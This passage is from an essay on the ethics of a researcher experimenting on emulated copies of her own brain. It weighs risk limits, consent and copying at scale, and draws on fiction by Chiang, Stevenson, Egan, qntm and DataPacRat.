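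The hour might also be much longer for the copy than for Mara. If the software runs a hundred times faster than a brain and she leaves it unattended for ten hours overnight, the copy could suffer for about six weeks. A limit on how long the copy may suffer should therefore be measured in the copy's time rather than the laboratory's.

Forgetting also removes a safeguard. A volunteer who remembers a dreadful session may refuse to do another. But a restored copy could willingly go through the same session many times, unless somebody told it what had happened to the earlier copies.

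A backup also doesn't help a copy that survives with an injury. In challenge trials, researchers try to have a rescue therapy ready for the person they have infected. If the edit leaves Mara's copy permanently confused, starting the backup gives her a second, healthy copy, but the first stays confused. Sandberg thought that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. An emulation that Mara herself damaged would have at least as strong a claim to her care.

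A committee could reasonably allow a copy with a recent backup and a guaranteed restart to take a higher risk of quick, painless destruction, but it should not relax its limits on suffering or lasting injury. Mara's 10 percent is a risk of lasting injury, so the backup does little to justify it.

### A thousand copies at 1 percent

Suppose Mara improves the edit until the risk of severe harm is only 1 percent. This just meets Resnik's standard, and a copy that cares about the research might sensibly accept it. She then starts 1,000 copies, and each one agrees. On average, 10 of them will suffer severe harm. If the harms are independent, the chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. Mara can be almost certain that at least one copy will be severely harmed, although none faces more than a 1 percent risk.

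The harms may not be independent, because the copies have the same brain. The 1 percent could reflect small accidents that strike each copy separately. But it could instead mean that there is a 1 percent chance that the edit is bad for minds like Mara's, in which case it would harm all of them. The expected number of victims is 10 either way, but the precautions Mara should take are different. If she edits the copies one at a time, watches each for long enough to detect any harm, and stops at the first severe injury, the figures are:

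| Procedure | Cause of harm | Expected victims | Chance of at least one victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 at once | Separate accidents | 10 | 99.996% |
| All 1,000 at once | Shared flaw in the edit | 10 | 1% |
| One at a time, stopping at first harm | Separate accidents | About 1 | 99.996% |
| One at a time, stopping at first harm | Shared flaw in the edit | 0.01 | 1% |

Going one at a time is therefore much safer in both cases, but if the accidents are separate, there will still almost certainly be a victim.

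Ordinary trials can also have thousands of subjects, but investigators have to find and persuade them. The challenge trials in the review took four decades to enroll just over 15,000 people. With enough computers, Mara could start that many copies in an afternoon. Limiting the risk to each subject has worked tolerably well partly because recruitment is slow, and copying would remove that restraint. A committee would therefore also need to limit the total expected harm and require Mara to ask for approval again before starting another batch.

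She also wouldn't learn much from the extra copies. If the errors are independent, going from 10 copies to 1,000 makes her estimate of the edit's average effect about ten times as precise but multiplies the expected number of victims by a hundred.

Philosophers disagree about whether copies that ran in exactly the same way would share a single experience of suffering, which should count only once, or have one each. Either way, Mara would learn nothing from the second copy that she had not learned from the first, so she would have no scientific reason to start the other 999.

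## What fiction shows about experiments on one's own copies

Nobody has edited a copy of herself, so there is no case history comparable to Golding's or Marshall's. Mara is also invented, and has only the hopes and fears that each argument requires. Several fiction writers have created more fully developed experimenters and worked out what each one agreed to and what followed. Such stories can serve as thought experiments. One coherent story in which a researcher's consent plainly doesn't cover her copy is enough to refute the claim that it always does, even though the events are fictional. But a story cannot show how likely an outcome is, because the author chose it.

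### A brain with no backup

Ted Chiang's *Exhalation*, in the magazine Lightspeed, is set among mechanical people who live on compressed argon. The narrator is an anatomist who wants to know how the brain stores memories. Fatal accidents usually burst the brain into flakes of gold, which leaves little to study, and nobody is willing to kill someone to find out. So he arranges four prisms to see the back of his own head, adds a microscope and tiny mechanical hands, and takes his own brain apart while he is conscious.

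He moves the parts onto a scaffold, swapping each air hose for a longer one before the part runs out of air. After moving the first part, he does some arithmetic to test his thinking, because he might not notice if he had damaged it. He has not told his colleagues, since they would have tried to stop him. One of them is due to visit after six days, by which time he expects to have either finished or died in the attempt.

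The narrator is the only person at risk and has consented, so the story tests the claim that a competent researcher may experiment on herself, and it does so without raising any question about copies. Chiang makes the claim attractive. The narrator says he "could not ask anyone else to risk themselves," and he discovers something that matters to everyone. Thoughts are patterns in flowing air, and the flow is weakening, so all brains are slowing down. Because these patterns vanish if the air stops, he also has no backup.

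The experimenter could have learned just as much from a volunteer's brain, since he discovers how memory works by looking through a microscope, not by introspection. His better reason for using himself is that he would otherwise have had to endanger someone else, which is a reason Mara cannot give.

The narrator's choice remains a useful example, even though Chiang had other things in mind than research ethics. In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, he says that one inspiration was a Philip K. Dick story about a man who learns he is a robot and opens his chest to look at the punched tape that is his consciousness. Mitchell (2018), in *Ted Chiang's Exhalation*, reads Chiang's story as an allegory of a society running out of vital resources.

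### The subject who wakes up with other aims

In Robert Louis Stevenson's *The Strange Case of Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (1886), Jekyll is a respectable doctor who has always hidden his pleasures. He makes a drug to separate his better and worse impulses, and takes it himself. In the last chapter, *Henry Jekyll's Full Statement of the Case*, he says he hesitated for a long time because "I knew well that I risked death."

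Jekyll's consent seems as good as Golding's, but the drug turns him into Hyde, who has his memories and none of his scruples. Hyde murders a man who had not consented to the experiment. Later, Jekyll begins to change without taking the drug, so he can no longer stop the experiment.

Jekyll considered the drug's risks to himself but gave too little thought to what he might do after taking it. Mill defends self-experimentation on the assumption that the harm stays with the experimenter. This is reasonable for a diet of rice, but less so for a drug that changes what the subject wants, or for a large edit to a copy. The edited copy might remember the study perfectly but no longer care whether it succeeds or whether anyone gets hurt. Jekyll tells himself that only Hyde is guilty. It would be a poor excuse for Mara to say the same of a copy that her edit had made cruel, because she chose the edit.

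Jekyll and Hyde's example shows only that shared memories do not guarantee shared aims. Hyde is wicked because Stevenson made him from the worst of Jekyll, and there is no reason to expect a larger working memory to make someone a murderer.

### The exit that Durham removed

In *Permutation City*, Greg Egan (1994) imagined an experimenter much more like Mara. Paul Durham has himself scanned, and his fifth copy wakes in a virtual apartment in Sydney. The first four copies ended their own runs within fifteen minutes of subjective time, using an exit that every copy must have. Nearly all copies in the novel come from people who were very old or dying, and 15 percent of these choose to stop, whereas every copy of someone young and healthy has done so.

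The fifth copy, whom Egan calls Paul, remembers agreeing to the experiment. Nobody forced or deceived him. But now that he is the copy, he sees that he found the courage to agree by thinking about the man who would stay outside, whose future held "absolutely nothing to fear." This is the weakness of relying on a copy's memory of consenting. Durham had also prepared himself to be a copy, and when four copies told him he did not have the strength for it, he decided that they had lost their nerve. Karnofsky hoped that imagining the copy's position beforehand would make people careful. It did little to help Durham, perhaps because the man deciding whether to try again had woken up outside every time.

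Paul tries to leave, and the lever comes off in his hand. He finds a note from Durham, who had realized after the scan that his resolve was weak. Durham could not afford another scan, so he paid someone to disable the exit and then started the copy. Paul is ashamed because the reasoning sounds like his own. He is sure he could never have done this to anyone else, but Durham could do it to a copy by thinking of it as self-control.

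Mara hoped that believing her copy was herself would give her permission. In Durham's case, that belief removes an inhibition. People accept hardships for themselves that they would never impose on a stranger, and they routinely override their own reluctance, for example when they get up early. A researcher who thinks of her copy as herself may override its reluctance just as easily.

Paul then insists on being a collaborator, not a "guinea pig," and Durham agrees at once. The agreement gives Paul little protection, because he can't leave or call anyone, and Durham has already rerun the earlier copies hundreds of times with changes to their surroundings, looking for a version that would stay.

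Their experiments test whether a mind can notice how a computer is running it. Paul counts aloud while Durham divides the computation among a thousand groups of processors around the world and scrambles the order of the steps. Paul feels nothing unusual, and he matches a control. He concludes, as certain as Humphry Davy was under nitrous oxide, that cause and effect are an illusion and that the universe is a cloud of "dust" in which conscious patterns find themselves. Durham replies that Paul's memories had to be the same whatever the truth was, so the result cannot support such a theory. On this question, the control's behavior is better evidence than Paul's experience.

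In a later chapter of Egan's novel, Paul decides that he no longer wants to leave, because he is beginning to glimpse answers that Durham had never dared to look for. This is the best argument for removing the exit. If the lever had worked, Paul would have died in a panic and missed something he came to value. Patients treated against their will sometimes thank their doctors later for similar reasons.

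But Durham could not have known that Paul would come to feel this way, and if Paul had stayed miserable, he would have had no way out. Durham had refused to let Paul stop when he wanted to, and he also disregards Paul's later wish to continue. When Durham's partner, Elizabeth, raises ethical objections to the experiment, Durham proposes to pause Paul while he thinks them over. Paul expects never to be restarted and protests, "You have no right!" Durham reaches for the control anyway.

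Egan then reveals that the man in the apartment was never a copy, according to SuperSummary's *Permutation City*. Elizabeth had arranged for the flesh-and-blood Durham to wake in the virtual room without his memories since the scan, so that he would learn what his copies went through. This finally made him the subject of his own experiment, though he had not agreed to it. He learned how it feels to be a copy, but the exposure did not make him careful enough to stop. He plans to make another copy, run it briefly and shut it down, because the experience also convinced him that the copy's life will continue elsewhere in the dust and that ending it does no harm.

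In a subplot, Thomas Riemann is a rich copy who killed a woman when he was young and was never caught. He makes a second copy from his deathbed scan and wakes it for a moment, during which it believes it is the dying man. After watching the recording, he decides that he cannot absolve himself through somebody else's death. Mara's claim to have shared the danger of her edit fails for much the same reason.

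### A scan that outlives the agreement

In "Lena," a 2021 short story by the writer qntm, a researcher volunteers for a brain scan and then loses control of how other people copy, modify and use the image. He agrees to the scan, but neither he nor the copies agree to much of what others later do with it.

The precedent argument assumes that the person who consents also runs the experiment. That was true of Golding, who could end his experiment by eating a salad. It is true of Mara on Thursday, but she may later change jobs, lose a lawsuit or die, and the file will still work. Someone who wants her good intentions to protect her copy has to make sure that nobody else can start it. She could limit the number of runs, give an independent guardian the only key, or delete the scan when the study ends.

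Some readers think that this takes the story too literally. In the online discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)*, the commenter TophWells called the story "a parable, not a prediction" about slavery and labor rights. TophWells noticed that the people in the story repeat a "cooperation protocol" whenever they start an upload, when they could do it once and save the result. The author seems to agree about the subject. In the title of a later essay, linked from MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), qntm says that the story isn't about uploading.

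This is a good objection to treating "Lena" as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the point about consent, which requires only that files can be copied. The shortcut TophWells suggests would create a new problem. If Mara's copy agrees on Wednesday, knowing it is the copy, and she saves it at that moment, every copy she starts from the new file will remember knowing this when it agreed, which Monday's form could not give her. If she got the agreement fairly, this would be an improvement, though each copy could still change its mind. But if she got it by wearing the copy down, every copy started from that file would also carry the effects of the pressure.

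### Copies that ask for the experiment

The case most favorable to editing copies comes from *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, an unfinished piece by the online writer DataPacRat, written as a user manual from 2040. LoadBear had his brain frozen when he died in 2028, and technicians scanned it nine years later. His copies have since offered the scan free to anyone who accepts their terms, because they want as many backups as possible so that at least one survives. By 2040, 2,387 copies are running.

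The terms forbid torture, require contact with outside parties such as a government, and give each copy a chance to pay off the cost of running it or go free. A user who wants to edit a running copy needs its permission, or an independent finding that editing without permission is the least bad option. Returning a copy to an earlier state also requires its consent, which a drunk copy cannot give.

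The running copies agreed to these terms, but a new copy did not. Its memories end in 2028, so it doesn't remember signing and has to learn from a prepared script that the agreement is in force. This is worse advance consent than Mara's form, but DataPacRat does not depend on advance consent. A new copy cooperates because the user can switch it off, and because a reputation for keeping promises helps all the copies survive. If the user breaks the terms, the copy considers itself free. The arrangement is closer to a labor contract with a very powerful employer than to a promise that binds a later self.

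The copies are nevertheless keen on experiments, and sometimes volunteer as research subjects to discover the bad effects of new mental modifications. If an upgrade cannot be reversed, a copy will probably refuse it unless it can first split in two, with one branch taking the upgrade and the other staying as it was. A copy that is bad at its job may ask for more copies to test permanent changes on, to find a change that helps without doing lasting damage.

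Copying makes self-modification safer here, because LoadBear always keeps an unmodified version. An ordinary person who takes an irreversible drug has no such backup. The copies also share an interest in the results, since any of them might want the same upgrade, and they report failures to one another. If each branch has agreed to take the upgrade if chosen, it is hard to see who could complain, since the risk falls on someone who wanted the test and accepted the chance of being its subject. Mara could adopt this arrangement, but she would have to let her copies propose the edits and decide who takes them.

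The manual describes a failed attempt by human traffickers to edit copies so that the copies could not report crimes. Twenty damaged survivors now run slowly in safe surroundings while researchers look for a cure. The manual is vague about whether the extra test copies are allowed to refuse. If they aren't, the copy that asked for them is in the same position as Mara.

Peer, another copy in Egan's *Permutation City*, is a simpler favorable case. He uses software to edit his own brain and takes on one chosen personality after another. He chooses the edits and lives with them, so he is a self-experimenter in the strict sense even though he is software.

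### What an invented copy can prove

Egan's copies of healthy people all want to die within minutes, while DataPacRat's copies settle in and look for work. The outcomes differ because each writer gave his copies the temperament his plot needed. DataPacRat made LoadBear a man who barely minds isolation, which would also be a sensible choice for a real first subject. Neither story would help a committee estimate how many of Mara's copies would panic.

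Fiction can also be wrong about what is possible. A critic's web page, *Dust*, argues that Durham could not have computed Paul's mind backward, because nobody can calculate a final state "complete with memories" without first calculating the states that lead up to it. When Egan later interviewed himself about the novel's most contentious points, his first question was about running a copy out of order. If the critic is right, the dust theory loses part of its support, but the missing exit is still a problem because it does not depend on the order of computation.

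The number of stories that end badly is not evidence of how often real edits would go wrong. An edit that works as planned makes a dull plot, so writers favor disasters for the same kind of reason that historians favor famous self-experimenters. Vivid writing adds to the distortion. In *Permutation City*, Durham asks a programmer to describe an imaginary world in enough detail "not to prove anything—but to persuade" a skeptic, and warns her not to underestimate people's imaginations. A reader who has spent a chapter with Paul may be persuaded of more than Egan's example supports.

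One safeguard is to change a detail of the story and see whether the judgment holds. Durham's note is insufferably smug, but most readers would object almost as strongly if he had written a tearful apology and still disabled the exit. Most of the objection would disappear if the exit had worked and Paul had stayed out of curiosity, even with the same smug note. The objection is therefore to the lack of a working exit, and it also applies to a considerate researcher like Mara. She could find out whether her own copy would want to use an exit only by giving it one.
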